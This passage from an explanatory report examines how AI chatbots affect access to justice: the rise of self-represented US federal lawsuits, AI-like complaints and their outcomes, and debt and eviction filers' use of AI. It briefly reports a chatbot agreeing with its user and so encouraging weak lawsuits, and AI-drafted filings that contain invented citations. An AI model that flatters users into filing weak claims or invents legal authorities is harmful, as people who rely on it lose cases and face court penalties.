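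A chatbot may lower this barrier for people who mention the problem without calling it legal, as in Arbel's mould example, but their wording affects the answers they get. When the Stanford students asked people to imagine an eviction notice, one beginner typed only "renters rights", while a more experienced user asked about eviction in Florida.

#### Unable to act on the answer

A person who gets a correct answer still has to act on it. The person with the bailiff's message had to make the call, with or without a script. Pleasence and Balmer found that doing nothing is sometimes rational, but that helplessness was the reason in a significant minority of cases. A chatbot mostly supplies knowledge, which is only one part of legal capability.

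Reassurance and reminders may help a little. One Reddit user facing eviction said ChatGPT reminded them to contact a free law firm each time they returned. But ChatGPT had also wrongly counted their caregiver grants as income, a mistake that could matter to someone whose benefits or legal aid depend on income. In the Stanford interviews, people most often said that after using the chatbot they would call or write to someone, so the value of its answer to them depended partly on whether anyone would reply.

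### Is the gap widening for people who don't use AI?

JUSTICE infers from the pattern of use that the justice gap "may be widening, not closing" for women, older people and the unemployed. The survey supports the claim that these groups use chatbots less, but JUSTICE is assuming that using a chatbot leads to a better result.

A group's average result changes by the share of its members who use AI multiplied by the average effect on each user. The table multiplies the JUSTICE figures for the youngest group (26%) and people aged 55 to 64 (10%) by invented effects on the chance of a fair outcome.

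| Effect on a younger user | Effect on an older user | Change for all younger people | Change for all older people | Younger people's relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 points | +10 points | +2.6 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| None | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 points | −5 points | −1.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| +5 points | +20 points | +1.3 | +2.0 | −0.7 |

If AI helps every user equally, young people gain 1.6 points more than older people because they use it more. If it harms users, people who avoid it are better off. Older people could still gain more overall if the few who use AI benefit much more than young users do. A larger gain for young people widens the gap between the age groups only if they were already doing at least as well as older people. If they were doing worse, it would help them catch up.

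The Reddit accounts are weak evidence on the size of the effect. Posters reported far more good outcomes than bad ones, but people may prefer to post about success, and nobody checked the results. Outcomes were favourable in 50% of the 18 accounts of disputes with a person who had no lawyer, and in 26% of the 31 accounts of disputes with a person who had one. With so few accounts, chance could explain the difference. The share was 46% in disputes with companies and institutions, even though they often have lawyers too.

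It is also unclear whether chatbot users were better served to begin with. They had tried more sources of help, which fits JUSTICE's view that they already had the digital means to get support. But they had used solicitors less and free advice services somewhat more, as people who could not afford a lawyer would be expected to do. Figures by income would show which description fits better.

People who don't use AI can fall behind those who do without becoming worse off themselves. But other people's use could also make them worse off, for instance if advisers spend so long reading AI-generated documents that they see fewer clients. Ellen Lefley, JUSTICE's deputy legal director, asks how services could use reliable AI for some people while directing in-person help to those who need it most. Non-users can also benefit indirectly. A daughter may ask a chatbot about her father's eviction notice,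 or an adviser may use one while helping him. A survey covering only the father's own use of AI would miss this help.

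## What has happened in the courts since people began using AI?

The number of US federal civil cases brought by people without a lawyer has risen from about 23,000 a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to more than 41,000, and their share of all federal civil cases has risen from about 11% to 16.8%. Most of the additional plaintiffs probably would not have sued otherwise, because the number of cases with lawyers has not clearly fallen. Outcomes have changed little. Judges still dismiss most of these lawsuits, and fewer than 1% end in an outright win. Three studies of court records suggest that AI explains part of the rise, but they don't establish how much. Few of these lawsuits resemble the eviction and debt cases that bring most poor people to court.

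### Nearly twice as many plaintiffs

Shah and Levy analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since late 2004, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation over products. The table gives their counts by federal fiscal year, which ends in September. The approximate numbers in the last column are calculated from their totals and percentages.

| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases | Other cases |
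|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022, average | 23,210 | about 11% | 193,000 |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 213,000 |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 186,000 |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 205,000 |

The number of self-represented cases is a better guide here than their share. The share stayed flat in 2023 because cases with lawyers also increased, and it rose steeply in 2024 partly because cases with lawyers fell.

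All of the growth came from plaintiffs, the people who chose to go to court. They filed an average of 19,705 cases a year without a lawyer between 2015 and 2022, and 39,167 in 2025. Over the same period, cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

Cohen-Sasson counted only plaintiffs and examined when the trend changed. He fitted a line to the quarters before ChatGPT's release, extended it and compared it with later quarters. Before the release, the self-represented share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Afterwards it grew by about 3 points a year, with no sudden jump, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. We would expect gradual growth if people were slowly taking up a new tool, but this method can't show what caused the change.

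Self-representation has grown mainly in certain kinds of lawsuit. Shah and Levy sorted 86 case types by how often people had represented themselves before AI. The self-represented share rose sharply in types where it was already high, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and barely changed in others, such as patents and insurance. In the same federal case records, Zhang and colleagues found that the share of civil rights plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 26% to 38%. Together with growth in civil rights cases overall, this increase accounts for about 10,000 more self-represented cases a year, roughly half of the total increase. In Social Security appeals, where representatives work for capped fees, the self-represented share fell.

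Shah and Levy see this pattern as a sign that AI has made complaints easier to write, since the courts publish standard complaint forms for most of the cases in the first group. That is plausible, but anything that pushed people to manage without a lawyer, such as lower incomes, would probably have its largest effect in cases where many people already went without one.

#### Immigration cases in Vermont

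The federal court in Vermont used to receive about 45 self-represented cases a year, and in 2024 it received 1,121. In nearly all of the new cases, an applicant for a green card or similar benefit asked a judge to make the immigration agency decide a long-delayed application. Online groups had shared instructions for filing these cases in Vermont, where the court is small and fast. A widely read Reddit guide described asking Microsoft Copilot for a draft and then paying a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to review it.

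This is limited help combined with self-help, at a tiny fraction of the usual price. It is also the study's clearest example of AI helping people bring claims that Shah and Levy consider legitimate. But the shared instructions may have mattered as much as the software, and Vermont adds less than half a percentage point to the national share.

The rise has probably continued. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 self-represented cases for 2026 "as of May". That pace is only slightly above 2025's if the count began in October, but far above it if the count began in January.

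### Entrants or switchers?

Court records don't show whether someone who sues without a lawyer would otherwise have hired one or not sued at all. If most of the new plaintiffs without lawyers had switched from using one, cases with lawyers should have fallen by a similar number. Shah and Levy describe those cases as essentially flat, and conclude that most of the new plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued, unless new clients have replaced those who switched.

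The yearly totals vary too much to rule out that many litigants switched from using lawyers to representing themselves. Cases with lawyers fell by about 27,000 between 2023 and 2024 and then rose by about 20,000, while self-represented cases in 2025 were 18,280 above their long-run average. With swings of that size, several thousand litigants a year could switch without a noticeable effect on the totals. The trend also depends on the starting year: Zhang and colleagues find 21% more cases with lawyers in 2025 than in 2022, but 3% fewer than in 2019. If nothing else had changed since 2019, switchers could account for about two-fifths of the growth in self-representation.

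More detailed evidence suggests that new litigants are entering the courts. Cohen-Sasson found that civil rights cases increased both with and without lawyers. In a broad group of other federal statutory cases, those with lawyers were already declining before ChatGPT. First-time filers brought 79.4% of the complaints that read like AI writing and 70.2% of the others. He counted plaintiffs as first-time filers if their names had not appeared earlier in his sample, which goes back to late 2017 and covers only these two groups of cases.

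This makes it unlikely that habitual litigants are producing most of the AI-like complaints. Shah and Levy reached a similar conclusion about the overall rise from a preliminary check of surnames. But a first-time litigant could still be a switcher who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Judging by plaintiffs' names, women brought 19.7% of the AI-like complaints and 15.0% of the rest. The difference is borderline, and it contrasts with the British survey in which chatbot users were more often men.

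Some people become entrants because lawyers turn them down, regardless of what they could pay. Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes Nan Zhong, who contacted about 80 lawyers and organisations before suing four universities for racial discrimination against his son. None took the case, so he and his son drafted the complaints with AI. They have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the complaints. Zhong fits the definition of an entrant, but as an engineering manager at Google he is not who people usually picture in the justice gap.

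### How the cases ended

Recent lawsuits are hard to compare with old ones because only the quickest have finished. Comparing all completed cases would make recent lawsuits seem to end sooner and more often in an early dismissal. Shah and Levy avoid this by using only cases filed at least 180 days before the end of their data, and comparing outcomes among those that finished within 180 days.

| Outcome for the self-represented party | Before AI | Since AI |
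|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

Dismissals and losses together fell from 79% to 76%, a small improvement at most, and the mix of cases may have changed. But because many more people filed, settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. At that rate, some 2,000 more self-represented people a year reach a quick settlement. Shah and Levy do not report what the settlements were worth.

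Shah and Levy expected easier filing to attract weaker cases, but they conclude that the quality of cases has hardly changed. Another explanation is that the new cases are weaker but better drafted, so the two effects cancel out. The table also leaves out longer cases, where not having a lawyer might matter more.

#### Complaints that read like AI writing

Cohen-Sasson's results are less encouraging. He collected 12,842 self-represented complaints from the civil rights and statutory groups and scored each for three features common in AI-generated text: sentences of similar length, frequent use of certain words and a varied vocabulary. He flagged the complaints with high combined scores. Among complaints that people wrote without a court form, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

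| Freely written complaints since ChatGPT | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints looked more professional but did worse. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI supplies citations and legal style, while federal judges want specific facts that make the claim plausible. Some of the cited cases may also be invented, and judges can impose penalties for citing them. He told Law360 that AI removes two filters on weak claims: the work of writing a complaint, and the lawyer who would have advised against filing it. A chatbot that agrees with its user may instead encourage them to file.

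These differences don't show that AI harmed anyone's case. People with weak claims may be more likely to use AI, perhaps because lawyers have already turned them down. The flag is also imprecise. Some complaints filed before ChatGPT's release score high enough to be flagged, and the flag may miss people who used AI only for research or heavily edited its text.

Timing is a more serious problem. The flagged share grew steadily through 2025, so flagged complaints are on average more recent than the others. Cohen-Sasson compares only finished cases, and a recent case that has already finished is more likely to have ended in an early dismissal. The gap in dismissals may shrink once more cases finish, and he acknowledges that unfinished cases could distort the results. Flagged complaints were also twice as common in some regions as in others, and the comparison does not adjust for differences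 between courts.

The win rates have attracted attention they don't deserve. eDiscovery Today reports that plaintiffs won 6.4% of lawsuits filed with AI, but that figure covers only the few cases that ended in a clear judgment for one side. Plaintiffs won 3 of those 47 cases, compared with 28 of 333 for the other complaints, and chance could easily explain the difference.

Opposing lawyers see cases that a better adviser might have saved. James Tyminski, who defends businesses in injury claims, told Law360 about a woman who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently written with AI. The court struck out most of them and dismissed her case. Tyminski thought a lawyer could have recovered something for her.

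### More activity in each case

A court's docket lists everything that happens in a case, including motions, replies, orders and hearing dates. Shah and Levy counted the entries from each case's first 180 days in the 54 of 94 federal district courts that had complete records. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases averaged 23.3 entries, up from 16.9 before AI. The average for cases with lawyers rose from 18.2 to 22.5.

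Self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries per court than before, because there were more of these cases and each had more entries on average. The figure covers only self-represented cases, although TechRound reports it as growth in the courts' overall docket activity. Almost all of the growth in entries per case came in types of case where self-representation was already common. In the other types, the average went from 19.0 to 19.2 entries per case.

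Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers are using AI too, and warn of an arms race in which both sides write more without resolving more disputes. Their counts of docket entries fit that account, but the two averages come from different sets of cases and don't show lawyers responding to self-represented opponents. The counts also don't measure how much each side wrote, since an entry may be a long motion or a one-line order.

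The extra work for opponents can be substantial. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs (2026)* points out that a defendant's lawyers must answer every claim, even one copied from a template, and check every citation. It acknowledges that there are no comprehensive data on how much AI has added to these costs.

The courts have not slowed down so far. The share of self-represented cases that finish within 180 days is about the same as before the pandemic. But judges can't keep taking on more work indefinitely, because only Congress can add permanent federal judgeships, and interim guidance bars judges from drafting opinions with AI. Arbel expects courts in these conditions to start narrowing people's rights or tightening procedure.

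### Did AI cause the rise?

Anyone with an internet connection could use ChatGPT from the day it was released, so researchers have no comparable group of plaintiffs who lacked access to it. Shah and Levy state that they do not identify a causal effect, although they call the rise "technology-driven" in their conclusion.

#### Traces in the documents

To look for AI directly, they drew 200 federal complaints at random for each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026.

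Lawyers wrote many of these complaints. The sample comes from a public archive where lawyers, journalists and researchers upload most of the documents, so it underrepresents complaints by people without lawyers. The sample shows that AI-generated text has become common in federal complaints, but not that AI led anyone to file.

Cohen-Sasson's sample contains only self-represented plaintiffs, so it allows a rough estimate of how much of the growth in their filings AI could explain. Their filings rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, an increase equal to about 35% of recent filings. Across all the complaints he scored, including those on court forms, the share that looked AI-written rose by 9.8 percentage points. Even if AI had prompted all the complaints in that 9.8-point rise, they would explain less than a third of the growth. The rest must come from AI use that leaves no visible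 trace, from other causes, or from both.

#### A comparison with prisoners

Zhang and colleagues use prisoners as a comparison group. About nine in ten prisoners' cases already involve someone without a lawyer, and most prisoners have little or no access to the internet. As in the Kansas City eviction study, they subtract the change in the comparison group, in this case within each of 89 federal districts. This removes influences that affect both groups, such as a new way of recording cases or a pandemic backlog.

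After 2022, the self-represented share rose more in ordinary cases than in prisoner cases. Measured from 2022, the difference between the two increases was 0.3 percentage points in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025. The two shares were already diverging before ChatGPT, and adjusting for that lowers the 2025 estimate to 5.7 points. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if AI had arrived in various earlier years. The three-year change was at most 2.4 points for those dates, compared with 4.6 for 2023–2025.

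The recent change is therefore unusual, but part of the 6.6-point estimate comes from a fall in the self-represented share of prisoner cases. In ordinary cases, the share rose by 5.2 points. These shares come from the yearly totals of the courts' administrative office. In the individual case records, which count cases differently, the prisoner share rose slightly instead. The prisoner share was also already 90%, so a nationwide push towards self-representation might hardly raise it.

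#### Household debt and weaker enforcement

In June 2026, Jason Tashea published a reply to Shah and Levy on the website of Georgetown Law. He argues that they overlooked economic hardship and politics, relied on an unreliable detector and unfairly described people without lawyers as a burden. Some of his figures don't match the studies:

| Tashea's reply | The court studies |
|---|---|
| The detector sample consisted of 1,600 self-represented filings | It mixed them with lawyers' complaints |
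| The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT | The share rose from 12.5% in 2021 to 14.1% in 2022 in one database, but that only restored its 2019 level |
| The share grew from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012 | In the court office's figures, it stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022 |
| The largest yearly jump came in 2025 | That is true of the number of cases, but the share rose more in 2024 |
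| People without lawyers lose 6% less and settle 3% more | Both are correct as percentage points, but dismissals rose by 3 points |

Tashea says that self-represented filings grew by 42% from 2008 to 2012, whereas Law360, citing the courts' administrative office, reports an increase of nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. The figures may differ because the two federal databases count cases differently. Either increase would support Tashea's point that a recession can push people into court without lawyers, but both are well below the 79% by which filings in 2025 exceeded their long-run average.

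His argument about debt fits the federal data poorly. He notes that American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025 and that people who fall behind on their debts get sued. But those people are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants in federal court fell. Hardship could still add plaintiffs, for example if people who lost their jobs sued their employers and couldn't afford a lawyer.

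Weaker federal enforcement is a better explanation for the kinds of cases that grew. By October 2025, the government's consumer protection bureau had dropped or reversed 42 enforcement actions. The Justice Department froze new civil rights lawsuits, and its civil rights division lost 70% of its lawyers. People who could no longer expect the government to act may have filed their own lawsuits. But this can explain only the later part of the rise, because nearly half of the increase above the long-run average had happened by September 2024, before the administration changed in January 2025.

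The prisoner comparison does not settle either argument. Prisoners have no landlord or ordinary employer and few use credit cards, so rising debt or weaker enforcement would mainly affect everyone else. Subtracting the prisoners' change would leave those effects in the estimate. In this comparison, most of the rise comes in 2025, when chatbot use was growing fast and enforcement was collapsing. Zhang and colleagues leave the exact cause open.

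Tashea's criticism of the detector is only partly justified. He objects that the accuracy study Shah and Levy cite did not test Pangram on legal text. But Shah and Levy ran Pangram on 800 complaints from before 2023, and it wrongly flagged at most one. This result is less reassuring for complaints by people without legal training or with weak English, because the sample included few of them. Tashea also warns that detectors miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. If so, the true share is higher than 18%.

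California's small claims courts provide some evidence against hardship as the main cause. Plaintiffs there fill in a one-page form and can't bring a lawyer, so AI saves them little drafting. Zhang and colleagues found no rise in these filings up to mid-2025, whereas a general increase in money disputes would probably have produced one. This evidence comes from only one state, but together with the timing and the growing traces of AI in complaints, it makes it likely that AI played a part. How large a part is unknown. Tashea told Law360 that nobody has yet shown whether AI is leading to cases that would otherwise never have reached court.

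### Most poor people's cases are elsewhere

Americans file about 20 million civil cases a year, and three-quarters involve at least one party without a lawyer, according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025). The 41,490 self-represented federal cases are fewer than three in a thousand of the cases in which a party has no lawyer. Federal courts mainly hear claims under federal law and disputes worth more than $75,000 between people from different states. Evictions, divorces and most debt cases go to state courts.

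Federal plaintiffs are also unusual because they chose to sue. They normally pay a $405 fee, about twice the typical state fee, and must state enough facts at the start to make the claim plausible. In eviction and debt cases, poor people are usually defendants, so a tool that helps write complaints may not help them.

Poorer people also filed more federal cases, but they account for less than half of the rise. Courts waive the filing fee for people who declare that they can't pay it, and Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Combined with his average filing counts, those percentages mean that cases with a waiver grew by about 31% and cases without one by about 72%. AI-like complaints were not significantly more likely, in the statistical sense, to come with a waiver than other complaints.

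Shah and Levy expect an even larger effect in state courts, where the rules are simpler. The available data can't confirm this. The National Center for State Courts' *Is GenAI revolutionizing court filings?* reports that contract cases, which include debt collection, rose by 21% in 2022 and 15% in 2023 across 28 states. ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of 2022, so it can't explain that year's increase. In a few places with monthly figures, including Los Angeles County and Pennsylvania, contract filings were also consistently higher from March to December 2024 than a year earlier, while filings in other kinds of cases showed no consistent rise.

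The center had no information on whether the people filing had lawyers or used AI. The extra cases may come largely from companies that sue in bulk. They also follow a long decline in state caseloads, which fell by 27% between 2012 and 2024, according to Thomson Reuters (2026).

All of these counts are American, and there seems to be no comparable study of courts or tribunals elsewhere. A study of benefits tribunals would be useful because people often appear there without a lawyer, and the person bringing the case is usually the one in need. In American debt cases, the share of defendants who respond would be a more useful measure than the number of new lawsuits, which reflects only what plaintiffs do. That share is only 4% in Oregon, and it should rise if AI is helping people who used to lose by default.

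## Do landlords and debt collectors gain more from AI than the people they sue?

Landlords and debt collectors are better placed to use AI than most of the people they sue, but nobody has shown that AI has led them to file more cases. American debt suits have risen steeply since 2022, and AI may or may not be one of the reasons, while eviction filings fell slightly in 2025. Defendants could gain a lot from AI, because a short answer to the court usually prevents an automatic loss and debt buyers' paperwork is often incomplete, but so far few debt defendants answer. Nearly all of this evidence is American.

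### From a batch of old accounts to a default judgment

A debt case often begins when a lender gives up on collecting a credit card debt and sells it, along with many others, to a debt buyer for a fraction of what the borrowers owe. The buyer decides which debts are worth suing over and files the cases in bulk. Massachusetts courts received 146,000 consumer debt cases in 2025, and three debt buyers brought more than half of them, according to GBH News' *Consumer debt collection cases spike 60% in two years in Mass. courts* (2026).

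The defendant may not recognise the company suing her, because she borrowed from a different one. In many states she must send the court a formal written answer before she gets a hearing date, and sometimes pay hundreds of dollars to do so, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Debt collection lawsuits*. If she doesn't answer, the company asks for a default judgment, which courts often grant with little or no checking. The company can then take part of her wages or the money in her bank account. In 35 states and Washington, D.C., the judgment can last at least ten years, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025). Massachusetts adds 12% interest a year, so an unpaid judgment of $2,000 grows by $240 in the first year.

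An eviction follows much the same course, except that the landlord wants the home back as well as the money. Landlords also file in bulk. In Albuquerque, New Mexico, and South Bend, Indiana, 100 buildings accounted for more than half of the eviction cases in 2025, according to *Preliminary Analysis* (Hartley, 2026).

| | Debt cases | Eviction cases (Los Angeles, 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs with a lawyer | Nearly all companies | 92% |
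| Defendants with a lawyer | Under 4% (US) | 14% |
| Defendants who respond | 6% (Los Angeles), 4% (Oregon) | Under half |
| Cases that end in default | 56% (Massachusetts, 2025) | About a third |

The eviction figures come from Stanford Report. The 4% figure for debt defendants with lawyers comes from The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). The description of plaintiffs comes from a former presiding judge of the Los Angeles court, in Engstrom and Engstrom's collection *Lessons from the Field* (2025). There are fewer default judgments than defendants who don't respond, partly because companies settle or drop some cases. The rows come from places with different rules, so they describe the imbalance only roughly.

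### Why AI may help the filer more

A debt buyer makes nearly the same claim thousands of times. It can pay for one good template, connect it to its account records and spread the cost over every case. It also learns which kinds of defendants answer a lawsuit and which judgments it can collect, whereas a defendant may go through the process only once.

Cheaper preparation also makes smaller debts worth suing over. As an invented example, suppose court fees and delivery of the papers cost a debt buyer $120 per case and preparation costs $80. If it collects 40% of what it sues for, it breaks even on a debt of $500. Arbel says filing costs now deter debt buyers from suing over debts below about that amount. If AI halves the preparation cost, the minimum falls to $400. Even free preparation would lower it only to $300, because court fees and delivery would still cost $120.

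David Freeman Engstrom says in The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026) that technology helps debt buyers analyse large batches of overdue accounts, so they can make money from smaller balances. But "technology" here includes ordinary databases and online filing as well as language models.

Landlords can buy similar tools. SourceForge's *EZ Evict USA* lists a service that imports evictions in bulk from a landlord's property management software, drafts the notices and prepares the court papers. Nori's *The AI Arms Race Is Coming for Tenants* names four more products and argues that landlords can now file hundreds of cases in a day, while legal aid offices still rely on fax machines. It gives no figures on filings, and some of these products may automate the work without AI.

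Mistakes also tend to hurt a bulk filer less than they hurt a defendant. A faulty claim can still win if the defendant doesn't respond. Keith Porcaro, quoted by the National Center for State Courts, calls the result "garbage in, garnishments out" (garnishment is the seizure of wages or bank funds). But MassLandlords' *Using AI Rental Forms Can Lead To Longer Evictions* warns landlords that an AI-written form can cost them thousands of dollars. It also reports that a law firm filed papers with AI-generated errors in an eviction case before Connecticut's highest court in March 2026.

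### Why AI may help the defendant more

Large filers had already automated much of their work before chatbots appeared, so AI may add little for them, while most defendants start with no help. A standard debt claim also tends to raise the same few defences: the company has sued the wrong person, the defendant has already paid, the debt is too old, or the company can't prove that it owns the debt. A free chatbot can explain these and draft a short answer in minutes.

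Filing an answer can help defendants because so many claims have gaps. Connecticut has required fuller evidence from debt buyers since 2011, but in a random sample of 88 of their lawsuits from 2021 and 2022, none met all the requirements. The debt buyer still won most of them by default, according to The Journalist's Resource. Worledge and colleagues found that the Los Angeles court also granted judgment on some defective claims. A defendant who had answered and pointed out the missing document might have won, or at least got a better settlement.

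Tenants may have similar opportunities to contest a case. Colorado Lawyer's *Democratizing Justice* argues that many have a usable defence they don't know about, such as that the landlord gave too little notice or delivered the notice improperly. A chatbot could spot such an error if the tenant gave it the notice and the date she received it.

This advantage could be temporary. Debt buyers can use the same AI as defendants to notice that a statement is missing, and they can do so before they file. But AI can't produce a genuine contract that the original lender has lost, so claims without evidence would remain weak. Filers could also drop cases when defendants answer and concentrate on people who don't respond. That would help the people who answer but change nothing for everyone else.

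More answers would also make bulk filing less profitable. In the example above, AI lowered the smallest debt worth suing over from $500 to $400. Suppose that ten more defendants in every hundred now answer, and each answer costs the debt buyer $300 in lawyers' time. The average cost of a case rises by $30, and the minimum rises to $475, even if the answers don't reduce what the debt buyer collects.

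Lenders' lawyers already describe this kind of extra work. Briggett writes in *AI-Fueled Pro Se Suits Pose Rising Risk For Lenders* that borrowers without lawyers use AI to file more sophisticated papers, which can complicate and prolong loan enforcement. Lee (2026) reports in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* that lawyers in mortgage cases see invented citations and discredited arguments. Both accounts reflect the industry's experience and concern people who chose to fight. The typical debt defendant never responds, and the Arizona website for tenants suggests that offering good drafting tools does not necessarily change that.

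Courts can still protect people who are sued if they check claims properly. Virginia and Washington passed laws in 2026 that require debt collectors to provide more documents and courts to confirm them. California, Connecticut and Minnesota have similar rules, but their courts may not be applying them thoroughly, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts. Courts will therefore need more time, or AI tools such as the Default Assistant, to check the documents.

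### Has AI led them to file more cases?

#### Debt collectors

Debt filings have increased. In Massachusetts they rose by more than 60% between 2023 and 2025. The National Center for State Courts' *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025* reports that, in the dozen states and territories that supplied figures, cases brought by sellers and creditors rose from about 86,000 in 2022 to more than 234,000 in the early data for 2025. Injury and property cases grew only modestly.

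The evidence that AI caused this is thin. The center's earlier brief on contract cases suggested AI as a possible cause but had no information on who had used it. Pew and the New York Times both refer to that brief when they raise the possibility, so they don't add independent support. In a reply on Georgetown Law's website, Tashea says other studies provide evidence of corporate filers using AI, but he doesn't name the studies.

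Diane Robinson, a researcher at the center, told The Journalist's Resource that she would be surprised if law firms weren't using AI for first drafts of debt claims. That is a reasonable guess, and some businesses offer this service. She said it is hard to test because a court can't tell whether AI drafted a competent claim and has no reason to ask.

Causes other than AI could account for much of the rise. Lenders and governments ended their pandemic relief, household debt reached a record, and some debt buyers decided to sue more often. Across four states that publish figures by company, the debt buyer LVNV Funding alone brought 23% of all debt cases, and its filings in 2025 were almost five times their 2019 level. A company with that large a share can change a state's figures through its business decisions, whatever software it uses. The rise in contract cases also began before ChatGPT's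 release, so AI may have added to the growth but didn't start it.

The clearest example of AI being used to start debt claims comes from England and involves small creditors. Garfield, an AI-powered law firm, says its clients have started more than 600 claims and that it recovered or resolved over £500,000 for them in just over a year, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. One client, a freelance consultant, won a claim for £7,000 in unpaid fees. In cases like hers, AI may be helping the weaker side.

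#### Landlords

The New York State Bar Association's *Report and Recommendations to NYSBA House of Delegates* (2024) was an early warning that AI would favour landlords. According to Poggio (2024), in *AI Legal Tools Could Be Too Pricey For Those Most In Need*, it predicted that landlords would probably use AI to bring more cases, while tenants might lack the same tools to respond. The prediction was not based on a count of cases. It rested partly on the concern that tenants might struggle to pay $20 a month for a chatbot, which matters less now that capable ones are free. The association's other concerns, internet access and the skill to use AI, still apply.

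The predicted surge hasn't appeared in eviction filings. The Eviction Lab, a research group at Princeton University, tracks places that contain about a third of American renter households. Hartley counted 1.23 million filings there in 2025, slightly fewer than the 1.25 million in 2024. Filings were above their 2023–2024 average in only 13 of 48 places. They were 30% above average around Austin, Texas, and 20% below average around Bridgeport, Connecticut.

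More recent eviction filing figures are also mixed. In the Eviction Lab's October 2026 update, filings over the past year were 17% above the baseline in Arkansas and 18% below it in Connecticut. *Eviction Filing Update* (Zarik and Hauge, 2026) reports that Minnesota's filings rose by 0.6% in the first seven months of 2026. Landlords in all these states can buy similar software, so local rents and rules probably explain more of the variation than AI does. These counts rule out a large national surge but not a small effect, since filings might have fallen further without AI.

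AI will plausibly affect debt cases before evictions. A debt buyer may hold many accounts that it has never sued over, and a lower cost per case makes some of them worth suing over. A landlord can evict only her own tenants, and then has to find new ones. Cheaper paperwork might make her file sooner when the rent is late, but lost rent and an empty flat probably matter more than the cost of the forms.

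### More responses can still mean more defaults

Default judgments can rise even when a larger share of defendants respond. Suppose a court receives 1,000 debt cases a year and 30% of defendants respond. AI then helps collectors file 20% more cases and helps defendants raise their response rate to 40%. If everyone who doesn't respond loses by default, and half of those who respond lose later, default judgments rise from 700 to 720 a year, and the total number of defendants who lose rises from 850 to 960.

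| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases filed | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Defendants who respond | 300 | 480 |
| Default judgments | 700 | 720 |
| Share of cases that end in default | 70% | 60% |
| All judgments against defendants | 850 | 960 |

The default rate falls from 70% to 60%, but filings rise from 1,000 to 1,200, so 20 more people lose by default. AI prevents 100 defaults among the original 1,000 defendants, but 120 of the 200 people who would not have been sued before default. To keep the number of defaults at 700, the response rate would have to reach about 42%, or 56% if filings rose by 60%, as they did in Massachusetts.

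In Massachusetts, by contrast, the share of debt cases ending in default rose to 56% in 2025, while filings also rose. If that share applies to all of the year's cases, about 82,000 people lost by default. Widespread access to chatbots hasn't been enough to reverse the trend there. It may still have helped some defendants, because the rise in defaults may partly reflect a change in the mix of cases. Filings by the debt buyer LVNV grew by more than 170% in two years, and people may be less likely to respond to a lawsuit from a company they have never heard of.

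The number of wrongful judgments depends on the quality of the claims as well as how many are filed. Worledge and colleagues found that 4% of defaults in Los Angeles had a defect that should have prevented judgment. At that rate, the example would have 28 wrongful defaults before AI and 29 afterwards. The number after AI would be 43 if hasty drafting raised the rate to 6%, or 14 if better drafting lowered it to 2%, even though collectors would file more cases.

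### What data would show who gains?

Answering this question would require courts to publish the number of filings, responses, defaults and final judgments for each large filer. Massachusetts comes close. Its new debt dashboard shows who files and in which postcodes, and the Massachusetts Trial Court's *Monthly Summary Process (Eviction) Report* (2026) counts eviction filings and defaults, but neither shows which side used AI.

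Researchers could better measure how AI affects debt collection lawsuits if they knew when large collectors adopted it. If a company started using it in Ohio a year before Indiana, they could compare how its filings changed in the two states, and use its competitors' filings to allow for changes in the economy. They would also have to audit a random sample of claims, since a company that files more cases might also have better evidence for them. Software vendors and collectors have most of this information, but little reason to publish it.

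A trial could randomly offer some defendants an AI tool for answering the lawsuit, then follow both groups until their cases end. The Los Angeles trial of new eviction notices will measure part of this, because some tenants get a link to an online tool for filing an answer. In debt cases, researchers should also record how much money companies collect, because a count of wins and losses may miss the benefit to a defendant who answers, settles for half and keeps her wages.

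## Who bears the loss when AI legal help is wrong?

The user usually bears most of the loss. A tenant who misses a court deadline because of her lawyer's mistake can sue the lawyer, complain to a regulator and, in California, have her case reopened almost automatically. If a free chatbot gave her the wrong date, she can ask a judge for a second chance but is unlikely to be compensated. People who replace a lawyer with such a tool therefore take on the risk of mistakes that a professional or institution would have borne. People who never had a lawyer already bore that risk, so for them it matters more whether AI causes losses they would have avoided by doing nothing. Most of the law on this is American, and much of it is unsettled.

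### One wrong date from five sources

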